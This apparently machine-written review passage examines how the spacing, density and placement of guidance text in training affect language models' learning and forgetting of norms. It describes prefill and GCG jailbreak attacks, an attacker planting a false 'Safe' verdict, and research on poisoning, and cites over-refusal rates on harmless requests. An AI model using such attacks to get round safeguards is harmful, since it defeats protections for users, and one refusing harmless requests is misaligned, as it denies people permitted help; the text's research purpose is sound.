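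How much blocks helped people depended on the rule. When Flesch and colleagues changed the rules so that each combined leaves and branches in a way that is hard to put into words, people scored similarly on the test after blocks and after mixing. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar division across earlier studies, in which people do better with blocks when a short rule governs the task and with mixing when none does. That would help reconcile the garden results with the experiments on painters, whose styles are hard to reduce to a rule.

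According to *The dynamic interplay*, networks benefit from mixing when they learn by changing their parameters, because this kind of learning is subject to catastrophic forgetting. They can also learn a rule from examples in their context without changing their parameters, but guidance text in the training data has to work through the parameters. The articles of a constitution are mostly short rules, and it would be a mistake to train a language model on them one at a time just because a human student might learn them best that way.

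Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, had to add two mechanisms to a network before it behaved like the human participants. One carried part of the signal for the current garden into the next trial, so frequent switching caused confusion. The other kept the rules apart by strengthening the links between each garden's signal and the internal units that handled its rule. Ordinary language-model training has neither mechanism. The 2018 study reduced forgetting more simply, by having a network learn to compress and reconstruct pictures of trees before it trained on the gardens. This fits McRae and Hetherington's result, though some forgetting remained.

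### What a language model keeps of a fact

These experiments used small networks and few tasks. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured forgetting in OLMo, an open language model, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the model could not already know them. They then took saved copies of the partly trained model and continued its normal pretraining, with these passages added to some of the batches. (A batch is the set of texts that a model trains on in one step.)

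A third of the passages appeared once. Another third appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, with the same wording, and the rest appeared at the same intervals but were reworded each time. After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the last words of test sentences. Some sentences came straight from a passage, some paraphrased it, and some required the model to combine facts from different parts of it.

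Each exposure raised these probabilities within a few steps, and they then declined until the next one. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage and smallest for those that combined facts. After the last exposure, the share of the total gain that the model retained followed a simple curve:

retention ≈ *c* − *a* × log₁₀(*t*)

Here *t* is the number of steps since the last gain peaked, *c* is a constant, and *a* is the rate of forgetting. (A base-10 logarithm fits the other figures in the paper.) For the 7-billion-parameter model saved after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, *a* for copied sentences was 0.25 when the passage had always used the same words and 0.21 when the wording had varied. The model lost between a fifth and a quarter of its gain each time the number of steps grew tenfold. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but it is a straight line against the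 logarithm of time, which eventually reaches zero, whereas a power law never does.

With identical repeats, the line reaches zero, meaning total loss, after roughly 100 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. This is a long extrapolation, because the researchers followed the model for only about 1,500 steps after the last exposure. When they made the batches sixteen times smaller, the line predicted total loss after only about 3 billion tokens. They suggest that a model never learns a fact that appears less often than a "learnability threshold", however long training lasts, because it loses each gain before the next exposure.

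Because every repeated passage came back after 100 steps, the experiment provides no direct evidence about spacing. It compares one exposure with ten, and identical wording with varied wording when amount and timing are held fixed. Identical repeats produced larger gains at first, but the model tended to forget them faster, and the two kinds of repetition had similar results by the end. Guidance text is closer to the passages with varied wording, since each reflection responds to a different document.

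If a model forgets norms at anything like the rate it forgets these facts, it is unlikely to forget many articles of a constitution between exposures. In the longest run of Minder and colleagues, with around 200 reflections per step, an article cited in only one of every 10,000 reflections would still appear about every 50 steps. The threshold may matter more for a norm's application to a particular subject. Reflections on deception in land surveying, for example, could be thousands of steps apart even though reflections on deception are common.

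### A toy model of spacing

A toy model can show how spacing would affect memory through fading alone, and what else a spacing effect requires. Suppose each exposure leaves a trace of size 1, which fades to (*L* + 1)^(−0.5) after *L* steps of other training, and the model's memory is the sum of all its traces. If four exposures all come 50 steps before a test, their traces add up to 0.56. If they come 80, 60, 40 and 20 steps before the test, the traces add up to 0.61, although the average lag is still 50.

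The spread schedule gives a higher total because the forgetting curve is convex, meaning it falls steeply at first and then flattens. Moving one exposure from 50 steps before the test to 20 adds 0.078 to the total, while moving another from 50 to 80 subtracts only 0.029. The logarithmic curve that Chang and colleagues measured is also convex, so the result does not depend on the exact formula.

This advantage comes from recency. Four exposures 5 steps before the test add up to 1.63, far more than the spread schedule, because all four are recent. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reports the same kind of spacing effect in a simulated memory that stored 100 facts three times each and added more noise to older traces. Widely spaced facts did best, but the paper notes that this may only be because their last repetition was closer to the test.

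Experiments with people usually rule this out by measuring the delay from the last study session. In the toy model, the matching comparison is between the spread schedule, whose last exposure comes 20 steps before the test, and four exposures that all come 20 steps before it. The clustered exposures give the higher value, 0.87 against 0.61, which is the reverse of what happens in people. Psychologists have had the same problem with their own models. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) notes that a sum of fading traces does not reproduce the spacing effect, and describes two remedies. One makes a trace fade at a rate that depends on how active the memory was when the trace formed. The other gives each new exposure only enough weight to bring the memory back up to a set level.

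Network training already does something like the second of these. If a model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, so the push is nine times as large when *p* is 0.1 as when it is 0.9.

To include this in the toy model, let full memory be 1, and let each exposure add half of whatever is missing at that moment. Four exposures in immediate succession then add 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06, a total of 0.94. Four exposures 20 steps apart add 0.50, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.39, a total of 1.75, because the memory has partly faded each time. These gains then fade as before:

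| Schedule | Equal gains | Shrinking gains | Shrinking gains, 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four 50 steps before the test | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 80, 60, 40 and 20 steps before | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| All four 20 steps before | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| All four 5 steps before | 1.63 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

With shrinking gains, the spread schedule beats the cluster that ends at the same time, as it does in people. A cluster just before the test still beats the spread schedule at the test, but after 11 more steps of other training the spread schedule has overtaken it, and after 100 the spread schedule is more than 1.5 times as strong as the cluster. With equal gains, the late cluster would stay ahead forever because all its exposures are more recent than any in the spread schedule.

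The model also reproduces a more detailed human result. Take just two exposures, separated by a gap of *g* steps, and a test *T* steps after the second one. A longer gap increases the gain from the second exposure but leaves the trace of the first one older at the test. Memory is strongest when

(*T* + *g* + 1) / (*g* + 1) = (4(*T* + 1))^(1/3)

The best gap between exposures is about 5 steps for a test after 20 steps, 23 for a test after 200, and 104 for a test after 2,000. As the delay before the test grows, the best gap gets longer but becomes a smaller share of the delay, falling from 25% to 12% and then 5%. Cepeda and colleagues found the same pattern in people, with the best gap falling from 43% of the delay to 8%.

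The toy model's steps do not correspond to real training steps. Its traces lose 90% of their strength within 100 steps, whereas the fitted line for identical repeats in OLMo implies a loss of about 40% over the same period. The evidence for shrinking gains is only partial. Chang and colleagues found that a passage's first exposure produced the largest gain, but that later gains were roughly equal. This is consistent with the toy model, which predicts only a mild decline after the first exposure when the gaps are 100 steps. A proper test would repeat the same passage at intervals of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, with the number of exposures fixed.

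### Spaced repetition in language models

*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It first measures how long a model with 100 million parameters retains ordinary web text after a single exposure, by comparing the model's loss on old training text with its loss on text it had never trained on. The old text's advantage shrank substantially between 1 billion and 5 billion tokens after the exposure. The curve looked the same whether the model had trained on 20 billion tokens or 500 billion. Chang and colleagues predicted much longer retention, but their model was 70 times as large and had trained on the facts ten times.

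Zuo and colleagues then repeated 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics many times, always in the same order, and varied the gap between repeats by adding different amounts of web text to each pass. The model's score on a mathematics test rose for a while, then fell as the model began to overfit, learning the training examples too specifically. The score peaked after about 30 passes with 0.85 billion tokens between repeats, about 125 with 0.95 billion, and about 175 with 1.6 billion. Doubling the 1.6-billion-token gap made little further difference.

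Wider gaps seem to have made repetition less harmful, up to a point, but the web text may also have helped independently of the gap. Adding 6% web text greatly improved the score over mathematics alone, even though it barely lengthened the gap. Each comparison holds the mathematics fixed but changes the gap, the mixture and the length of training together.

Another result from the same paper more directly supports the idea of shrinking gains. When repeats were 4 billion tokens apart, they lowered the loss on unseen text as fast as new text did. Repeated text seems to be as useful as new text once the model has forgotten the original.

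Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, borrowed a schedule from software for memorizing vocabulary. After each successful review of a text, the wait before its next review grows, from 1 step to 6 and then by a factor that starts at 2.5. If the model's loss on the text is too high, the wait returns to 1 step. They updated two existing models with new Wikipedia text while reviewing old articles, chosen either by this schedule or at random. In both cases, old articles could fill up to 20% of each batch.

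The model with 1.1 billion parameters answered 25.2% of questions about the old articles correctly with random review and 49.0% with scheduled review. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the scores were 46.2% and 51.6%. Atreya and colleagues attribute the difference to scheduling, but their scheduler also determines which texts return. The total amount of review can differ too, because new texts fill the remaining places when too few old ones are due.

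The larger of the two gains is also hard to interpret. The questions are modelled on a multiple-choice exam with four options, where guessing would score 25%. Without any review, the smaller model scored 11.7% on old articles, which suggests that it had lost the ability to answer in the required format. Scheduled review may have preserved that ability more than knowledge of the facts. The gain also depended on how much of each batch old articles could fill. When the share was 5% or 35% instead of 20%, the scheduled model's score fell by about half.

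In this literature, "spacing" can also mean something other than the timing of a text's repetitions. *Right Time to Learn* (2025) uses it for a delay between training a teacher network and training a student network that imitates it.

None of these experiments used guidance text, and none varied only the gap between exposures. Together they make it plausible that immediate repetition wastes exposures, but they don't show that a developer would gain anything by spacing comments further apart when they are already thousands of steps apart.

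### Which human explanations apply to networks

The familiarity explanation of spacing holds that people process an immediate repeat less fully, which closely resembles the shrinking gains in the toy model. Cepeda and colleagues doubted this explanation because it does not easily account for why the best gap grows with the delay before the test. In the toy model, shrinking gains and fading traces together produce that growth. A long gap leaves the first trace older at the test, but this matters less as the test moves further away. The objection is therefore weaker for networks than for people.

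The version of the explanation in which people get bored with a repeat and stop paying attention, or decide they already know the item, does not apply to networks. A network can't skip a text in its batch, and only the prediction error determines how much it learns. Advice based on keeping a learner interested, such as varying the tone of comments for its own sake, therefore has no basis in how networks train. Variety could still help by making comments harder to predict.

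The retrieval explanation applies in part, since training on a comment resembles a test with feedback. But a person who waits too long may not recognize the repeat, and then loses the benefit of being reminded. A network can learn from a repeat without recognizing it. When it has forgotten something completely, its error is large and so is the update, as the repeats 4 billion tokens apart suggest. If the gap is too long, the network loses the old trace, but the new one is no weaker.

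Chang and colleagues provide some support for the context explanation. Their models tended to forget facts more slowly when the wording varied than when it was identical each time. A plausible reason is that updates from different wordings have only the fact in common, so less of what the model learns is tied to one phrasing. It is not yet known whether varying the kind of document also slows the forgetting of norms.

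The leading explanation for why mixing helps people learn is that they compare neighbouring examples. This explanation applies least well to neural networks, because a model training on one document has no access to the other, and the two documents' effects on its parameters just add up. Mixing separate documents still helps a network because it prevents one norm from overwriting another.

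## How often guidance appears

If comments on a norm come close together, a model has less time to forget the norm between them, but each comment may teach it less. Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of how often guidance should appear, training four models that differed in the distance between safety verdicts.

### A verdict every 100 to 1,000 words

Li and colleagues set the maximum segment length at 100, 200, 300 or 1,000 words and put a verdict after each segment. The models had 360 million parameters and trained on 25 billion tokens of educational web text, a quarter of what the main models trained on.

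The researchers then attacked the finished models in two ways. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. In a GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) attack, a program searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes the model more likely to comply when the string is added to the end of a harmful request. They ran the GCG attack on two sets of requests, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench. The table gives the share of requests each model complied with and, in brackets, the share it did not refuse.

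| Maximum words between verdicts | Prefill attack | GCG attack, DirectHarm4 | GCG attack, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% (28%) | 4% (21%) | 1% (4%) |
| 200 | 27% (43%) | 30% (79%) | 22% (48%) |
| 300 | 39% (58%) | 24% (83%) | 31% (45%) |
| 1,000 | 33% (56%) | 6% (61%) | 24% (52%) |

The model with the most frequent verdicts did best on every test, but the others showed no steady trend. Moving from 300 words to 1,000 lowered compliance on all three tests, whereas a steady benefit from density would have raised it.

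The 6% compliance rate in the last row is especially odd because that model failed to refuse 61% of the requests. More than half of its answers therefore neither refused nor complied. They were probably nonsense, which counts as harmless, so the low rate is weak evidence that a verdict every 1,000 words protects a model.

Chance could explain some of the pattern too. The prefill attack used 330 requests, and the four models complied with 70, 89, 130 and 109 of them. The differences between 70 and 89 and between 130 and 109 could easily come from the choice of requests. The difference between 70 and either 109 or 130 is too big for that. But Li and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no estimate of how much the results would vary if they retrained the same model.

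More seriously, the interval also changed in post-training. The example answers had the same maximum segment length as the pretraining documents, so a model pretrained on a verdict every 100 words also learned to check its own answers about every 100 words. Because an "Unsafe" verdict ends the answer, each check is another chance to stop. Suppose each check catches harmful text 60% of the time, independently of the others. One check would then miss 40% of harmful answers, while three would miss about 6%. A model that checks three times would therefore look much safer without being any better at judging text.

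The prefill attack should be especially sensitive to how often guidance appears. An answer normally opens with a verdict on the user's request, but this attack replaces that verdict with a harmful opening. The model's next verdict comes at the end of a segment, which could be the end of the whole answer if the segment limit is 1,000 words.

More frequent checks explain the GCG results less convincingly. All four models should open their answers with a verdict on the request, unless the added string suppresses it, yet compliance on DirectHarm4 rose from 4% to 30% when the interval went from 100 to 200 words. The difference in training may have mattered, since 25 billion tokens of text contain about 190 million verdicts at 100-word intervals, twice as many as at 200-word intervals.

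Among the main models, which have 1.7 billion parameters, the one trained without verdicts complied with 64% of requests under the prefill attack. Compliance was 65% with verdicts only in pretraining, 18% with verdicts only in post-training, and 7% with verdicts in both. If post-training accounts for most of the drop, changing the interval in that stage could have produced much of the difference between the four smaller models.

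The interval experiment therefore varies the density of guidance, the amount of guidance and the finished model's behaviour all at once. It supports using a short interval throughout this recipe, but it does not show that dense verdicts in pretraining teach a norm better. Measuring how well each model classifies unsafe text would have tested this more directly, because the number of checks per answer does not affect classification. Li and colleagues report only the attack results for the four intervals.

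### Counting insertions and counting tokens

Verdicts placed every 100 words appear far more often than the reflections of Minder and colleagues, but the difference is much smaller by share of tokens. The table makes the same comparison for all four intervals, again assuming five tokens per verdict.

| Guidance | Insertions per billion tokens of text | Tokens per insertion | Share of all tokens |
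|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict every 100 words | 7.5 million | 5 | 3.6% |
| Verdict every 200 words | 3.8 million | 5 | 1.8% |
| Verdict every 300 words | 2.5 million | 5 | 1.2% |
| Verdict every 1,000 words | About 1 million | 5 | 0.5% |
| One reflection in a tenth of documents | 0.1 million | 53.4 | 0.55% |

The last two rows have almost the same share of tokens, although one has ten times as many insertions. The figure for 1,000 words allows for short documents, which get a verdict at the end however long the interval is. If documents average 1,000 tokens, as they do in the corpus of Minder and colleagues, most get only one verdict. The verdict shares are estimates. If each marker is a single token, "Safe" takes three tokens instead of five, and the share for the 100-word interval falls to about 2.2%.

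Neither measure accounts for how much a model can learn from an insertion. In filtered educational text, nearly every verdict is "Safe". If one in a hundred is "Unsafe", a model that ignores the text and always gives "Safe" a probability of 99% has an average loss of only 0.056 on the verdicts. More than four fifths of that loss comes from the unsafe segments, so those are the ones the model can still learn from.

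Shorter intervals between verdicts mostly add "Safe" verdicts, because the number of harmful passages in the corpus stays the same. They also make "Unsafe" verdicts more precise, since a verdict on 100 words locates the problem better than a verdict on 1,000. A reflection gives the model more to predict than a verdict does, because it includes a detail of the passage and the norm at stake. One reflection could plausibly teach the model more than ten verdicts, but no experiment has compared them at an equal number of tokens.

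### A small number of documents can be enough

The number of guidance comments and their share of the text usually rise together. But if a developer doubles the ordinary text without adding guidance, the number of comments stays the same and their share falls by about half. Whether this weakens the guidance's effect depends on whether the number or the share matters.

Some evidence suggests that a modest number of documents can have a large effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,700 synthetic documents totaling 5.12 million tokens. The documents were stand-alone texts, such as institutional reports, rather than comments on other texts. They presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions and helpful AI systems naturally have, and never told the reader to care about animals.

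The model answered 26 questions about situations that affect animals in areas such as farming, wildlife management and urban planning. Another model judged each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives. The model scored 77%. The same model scored 40% after training on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

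That comparison overstates the advantage of documents because the two versions trained on different amounts of data. In the question-and-answer version, only the answers counted towards the loss, which left about 0.19 million tokens, a twenty-seventh of what the documents supplied. A better control was a model trained on documents about urban density that were produced in the same way. It scored 45%, while the model trained on animal documents scored 56%, so the content of the documents made a difference of 11 points.

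The effect did not last. After 2,500 examples of ordinary instruction training, the version trained on documents still led the question-and-answer version by 47.9% to 41.7%, but after 5,000 examples the two scored about the same, at 52.2% and 51.7%.

Llama 3.1 had already trained on trillions of tokens, so these documents were less than a millionth of all its training text. But they were the only text in their stage of training, which came near the end. The study shows that a few thousand documents can shift a model's answers when they come all at once. It did not test whether the same documents would have had any effect if scattered through pretraining, and it did not vary their number within one set-up.

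*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that roughly the same number of planted documents can change the behaviour of models of very different sizes. This also suggests that the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data.

### Thresholds in the share of training text

The best evidence that a type of text's share of the training data matters comes from Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They wrote biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They trained models on these biographies mixed with web text in different proportions, then tested how many of the details each model could complete.

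The models learned almost nothing when biographies made up too small a share of the training text. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies scored near zero when they made up 30% of the text or less, and 80% when they made up 40%. A 70-million-parameter model trained on fewer biographies began to improve steadily only when their share was above 30%.

Longer training did not make up for a low share. In the 40% mixture, the 410-million-parameter model trained on each biography about 100 times. Gu and colleagues also trained a model of that size on a 20% mixture for four times as long. It saw each biography about 200 times but learned far less, and its score stayed near zero. For the smaller model, even 3,000 exposures per biography were not enough at a 20% share.

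This is one of the few experiments in which density matters even when the denser version does not contain more material. The result also conflicts with a simple reading of the spacing effect, since the failed runs had more biographies, spaced further apart.

Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to a model's limited capacity. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so the benefit of storing a fact depends on how often the fact comes up. Suppose a model has room for one more bit of information, and a detail of a biography comes up three times per billion tokens. Storing one bit of that detail saves three bits of loss over those tokens. If using the same bit for a pattern in web text would save five, the model stores the pattern instead, however long training lasts. If the biographies become twice as frequent, storing the detail saves six bits and becomes the better use of the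 space. All the biographies are equally frequent, so they become worth storing at the same point, which is why the change is so sudden.

A larger model has already stored the most useful web patterns, so its next bit saves less and rarer facts become worth storing. If *M* is the number of parameters, the theory predicts that

lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

where α measures how fast the loss on web text falls as models grow. The researchers estimated α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and measured an exponent of 1.152. On the measured figure, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

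This helps to reconcile the threshold with evidence for a constant number of documents. Developers usually train larger models on more text. If the text grows in proportion to the model, a model ten times as large trains on ten times as much text and can learn from facts 14 times as rare. It then needs 10/14 as many exposures, or about 30% fewer. What a model learns can therefore depend on frequency even though the necessary count changes little with scale. This calculation would fail if a developer added text without enlarging the model, because a fixed set of comments would become rarer while the threshold stayed the same.

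The articles of a constitution probably appear often enough to be well above any such threshold. If half of Minder and colleagues' reflections each cite one of the 35 articles, and the citations are spread evenly, each article appears about 1,500 times per billion tokens, compared with about three for the biographies that the 410-million-parameter model learned. An article's application to an unusual subject is more likely to fall below the threshold, just as it is more likely to be forgotten.

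A norm is also more like a skill than a fact, since the model has to apply it to new cases. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when they tested whether models could calculate the slope between two points, with new numbers each time. So thresholds can apply to skills as well as memorized details, although calculating a slope is much simpler than judging a case.

If some guidance falls below the threshold, covering less can work better than covering everything. In one set of runs, Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share of the text fixed but included only some of the people, so each person appeared more often. The model learned almost none of the 1.28 million people when all were included. It still scored near zero with 62.5% of them, but scored 37% with half.

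They also condensed real Wikipedia biographies to one line with only a name, birth date and occupation, and added these lines to the full texts without raising the overall share. When the short versions came to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. The equivalent for guidance text would be a shorter constitution, or brief restatements of its articles among the longer reflections.

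### The same share at two scales

In two of Minder and colleagues' training set-ups, the reflections that serve as guidance happen to make up nearly the same share of the text, about half a percent, but their total amount differs. The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens with about 10 million reflections. The larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens with 51.4 million reflections.

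Reflections helped the larger model more. On moral dilemmas, reflections throughout pretraining lowered the share of risky choices by about 2 percentage points in the smaller model and 18 in the larger one. On the hardest questions about the constitution, the gain rose from about 6 points to 18. If the effect depended only on the share of reflections in the training data, the gains should have been the same in both models. But the larger model also had more parameters and five times as much ordinary text, either of which could have helped it use the same guidance better. Testing a 3-billion-parameter model with only 10 million reflections in its 500 billion training tokens would help tell these explanations apart.

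*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* varied the amount of guidance more deliberately. Its models had to choose crews for trading ships. The midtraining documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules in some versions and dispatchers who maximize profit in others. The amount of guidance ranged from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, always with an equal amount of replay, so guidance was always half the text.

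The largest model was midtrained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned only on cases where the charter and profit pointed to the same crew. It followed the charter in 90% of test cases where the two pointed to different crews. That figure dropped to 13% when 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter. Across three model sizes, changes like this to the fine-tuning data affected behaviour more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining text about the charter did.

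Guidance had no effect on a model with 4 billion parameters at any dose from 1 million to 50 million tokens. Half of the model's midtraining text was guidance, so a low share cannot explain the result. Both results suggest that developers cannot count on more guidance to make up for a small model or later contrary examples.

### Diminishing returns

Repeating guidance can have little benefit even when nothing later contradicts it. At the smaller scale, Minder and colleagues trained one model on every reflection twice and another on each reflection once, throughout pretraining. The first scored 36% on the constitution test and the second scored 37%. The result shows no benefit from doubling the reflections on this measure, although the timing also differed.

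Minder and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0 to 60%, keeping the total at 300,000 conversations. Attack success fell sharply once safety examples made up 5% of the conversations (15,000), and only a little more at higher shares. Scores on the constitution test and the moral dilemmas hardly changed at any share, so adding examples helped only with what they directly taught.

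Longer insertions further improved resistance to attacks. Li and colleagues tested a variant of their method that added a hint of about 15 words to each verdict. The hint described how the next segment would follow from the last. If a hint takes 20 tokens and comes every 100 words, the inserted text rises from under 4% of the total to about 16%. With the hints, compliance under the prefill attack fell from 7% to 0.3%.

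The hints did not make the behaviour last. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on school mathematics, with no safety examples and no marker to prompt a verdict, harmful compliance rose from zero to 33.5%, compared with a rise to 20.75% without hints. Each hint describes the next passage instead of judging the previous one, so this variant tests the amount of inserted text more than the amount of guidance.

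### What dense guidance costs

Replacing some ordinary text with guidance has done little harm to general performance so far. Li and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8% on six tests of general knowledge and language when trained with verdicts throughout, against 47.6% without them. The version with hints averaged 48.8%, so the extra text did not visibly lower scores.

Minder and colleagues also found that models trained with and without reflections had similar general abilities, except that the larger models with reflections in midtraining did slightly worse. They suggest that this could be chance, or that representing the commenting character uses capacity that would otherwise hold facts. The experiments with biographies show that specialized text can reduce general abilities when its share is high enough. At 30% of the mixture, biographies lowered the 410-million-parameter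 model's average on general tests by about two points.

Frequent checks could also make a finished model refuse harmless requests. If each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an answer with two checks stops wrongly about 2% of the time, and an answer with six checks about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues did not find this in practice. On 300 ordinary requests, a judge rated 96% of answers helpful with verdicts and 94% without, a difference of seven answers. They did not report this test for the models with different intervals, so it is not known whether shorter intervals cause more false alarms.

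In Minder and colleagues' experiments with different kinds of reflections, the models refused 13.6% to 17.2% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive. SafeLM, the earlier model with harmfulness tags, refused 33.2%. SafeLM also trained on rewritten documents and examples of refusal, so the tags may not explain its higher rate. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, the rate fell to 17.3%, which suggests that SafeLM's original post-training was the main cause.

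Generating guidance can take more compute than training on it. Minder and colleagues needed about 13,000 GPU-hours to generate their reflections and 6,300 to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model on the full corpus. At the same rate, a reflection for each of the 500 million documents would take about 127,000 GPU-hours. The compute needed to generate guidance does not depend on the size of the model being trained, so it would be a much smaller share of the total for a large model. Short verdicts need only a small classifier, so inserting them at high density is more practical.

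Annotating more documents takes extra training time in the format Minder and colleagues use. Each annotated document gets its own 2,048-token window and fills only about half of it on average, while ordinary documents share windows with no space between them. Annotating every document this way would nearly double the length of the run, though developers could avoid most of that increase by packing annotated documents together too.

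Dense guidance is also likely to become repetitive. When Minder and colleagues tested prompts for generating reflections, a recurring fault was a stock opening that would have suited any topic. The judge model gave lower scores to reflections with these openings. Harmless documents led to long, aimless reflections, which the researchers fixed by asking for one very short sentence.

That fix makes comments on harmless text easy to predict, so the model learns little from each one. Every document the classifier flagged already has a reflection, so covering more documents would mostly add comments on harmless text. A second reflection in a flagged document could teach the model more, provided it responds to a different passage. Minder and colleagues already vary the wording in a related case, where some documents appear several times in their corpus and each copy has a separately written reflection.

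Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings" across documents covering 40 subject areas, to strengthen the link between compassion and good results. They thought this might also help the effect survive later training, but the advantage disappeared within 5,000 examples. They did not train a version with more varied wording, so it is unclear whether the repetition helped, harmed or made no difference. The choice of generator did affect the score on the animal test, which was 47% with documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 37% and 38% with documents that two other models wrote from the same template.

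## Where in a document guidance is placed, and whether the model must produce it

The same comment can teach a model different things depending on whether it comes before or after the passage it concerns. A language model predicts text from left to right, so it can use a comment only when predicting the text that follows it, and it can learn to write a comment only from the text before it.

### Conditions and judgments

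Let *c* be a comment and *d* the passage it concerns. Depending on which comes first, the model learns one of these pairs of probabilities:

comment first: p(*c*) × p(*d* given *c*)

passage first: p(*d*) × p(*c* given *d*)

The probability of finding a given comment and passage together is the same whichever is predicted first, so the two orders contain the same information. But putting the comment first gives the model practice at writing passages conditioned on such a comment, while putting the passage first gives it practice at judging the passage.

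Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 stories about people who sell used cars. In 100 of them the seller gets away with fraud, and a classifier catches 80 of those. If the label "Bad" comes before those 80 stories and "Good" before the other 920, a developer can start every new story with "Good". A model that has learned the corpus well will write a story of successful fraud about 2.2% of the time (20 out of 920) instead of 10%. If the labels come after the stories, the model will still write such stories 10% of the time but label 80% of them "Bad", which helps only if the label has some consequence, such as ending the answer.

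### Tags and critiques that come first

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" tag before every sentence or line of code in the training data, based on an automatic scorer's rating. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. Each model had one of three aims: to avoid offensive language, to avoid revealing personal information, or to follow Python's style guide. To generate text, the researchers prompted the model with the "good" tag.

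This cut the average toxicity score of the generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model had still trained on the offensive sentences, but it had learned them as the kind of text that follows a "bad" tag. Tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. That result favours dense tags, but sentence tags also describe their text more precisely, which may account for some of the difference.

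Korbak and colleagues also tried adding tags later in training. They trained models on plain text first, then on tagged text for 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens, about half or a tenth of the amount in the full run. Tagging from the start reduced offensive text much more effectively than either. But the late models also trained on fewer tags, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

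*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two tags with richer descriptions of quality. A language model rated documents on traits such as expertise and accuracy, and wrote a critique of one or two sentences for each. The researchers then put either a five-level quality label or the critique at the start of the document. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with labels on part of its data averaged 48.7% on eight tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The same model trained on plain text averaged 43.1%, even though it could use the same labels at test time.

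The improvement depended on having the label in the prompt. Without it, models trained this way performed about the same on mathematics and coding tests as models trained on plain text. If moral comments at the head of a document worked like this, a model would follow a norm when its prompt opened with such a comment and otherwise behave as if it had never trained on one, so it would not have internalized the norm.

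Training on longer critiques did not clearly help more than training on short labels. In a run that continued from a partly trained model, Cui and colleagues' models averaged 53.1% with labels and 55.7% with critiques. But the model trained on plain text also scored higher with critiques in its prompt (49.6%) than with labels (46.8%). Training on critiques therefore added 6.1 points, and training on labels added 6.3. The critiques' higher score seems to come from the information they add to the prompt at test time.

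The model can learn to write the opening comment itself, so the user or developer doesn't have to supply it. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) put short descriptions of topic, subject area and events before pretraining documents. In post-training, they placed a description between the user's request and the answer. The finished model writes a description first and then an answer that fits it. They wanted to keep answers varied, since post-training tends to make them more alike. In a story-writing test, the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter base model and its ordinary post-trained version.

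Springer and colleagues masked the descriptions from the loss in post-training, so that this stage would teach the model how to answer but not which descriptions to write. A developer could do the same with moral comments, letting the assistant write a sentence on what is at stake before it answers and masking that sentence from the loss. This would only partly protect what the model learned about such comments in pretraining, because training on the answers changes parameters the model also uses to write the comments.

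### Verdicts that follow the text, and tags scattered through it

Li and colleagues put each verdict after the segment it judges, so their model practises judging. When classifying responses, a model with verdicts only in post-training caught 80% of the unsafe ones, and a model with verdicts in pretraining as well caught 91%. The share of "Unsafe" labels that were correct fell from 98% to 95%. Adding verdicts to pretraining also greatly increased their number, so this shows that practice in judging helps, but not that verdicts work best after the segment.

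A verdict in the middle of a document also comes before the next segment, so the model can condition that segment on the verdict. An attacker might exploit this by planting a "Safe" verdict at the start of a harmful answer. Li and colleagues tried this in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where a harmful request asks which drug would cause a particular injury. They opened the model's answer with either "Safe" or the word "the", and counted whichever worked better for the attacker. The model complied 7.6% of the time, so a false verdict rarely misled it.

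SafeLM, the earlier model with harmfulness tags, placed them more loosely. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, inserted a tag at random positions in unsafe passages, up to 5% of the length of the text. Li and colleagues object that a tag can come before the harmful content, and that the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam, a procedure for generating answers.

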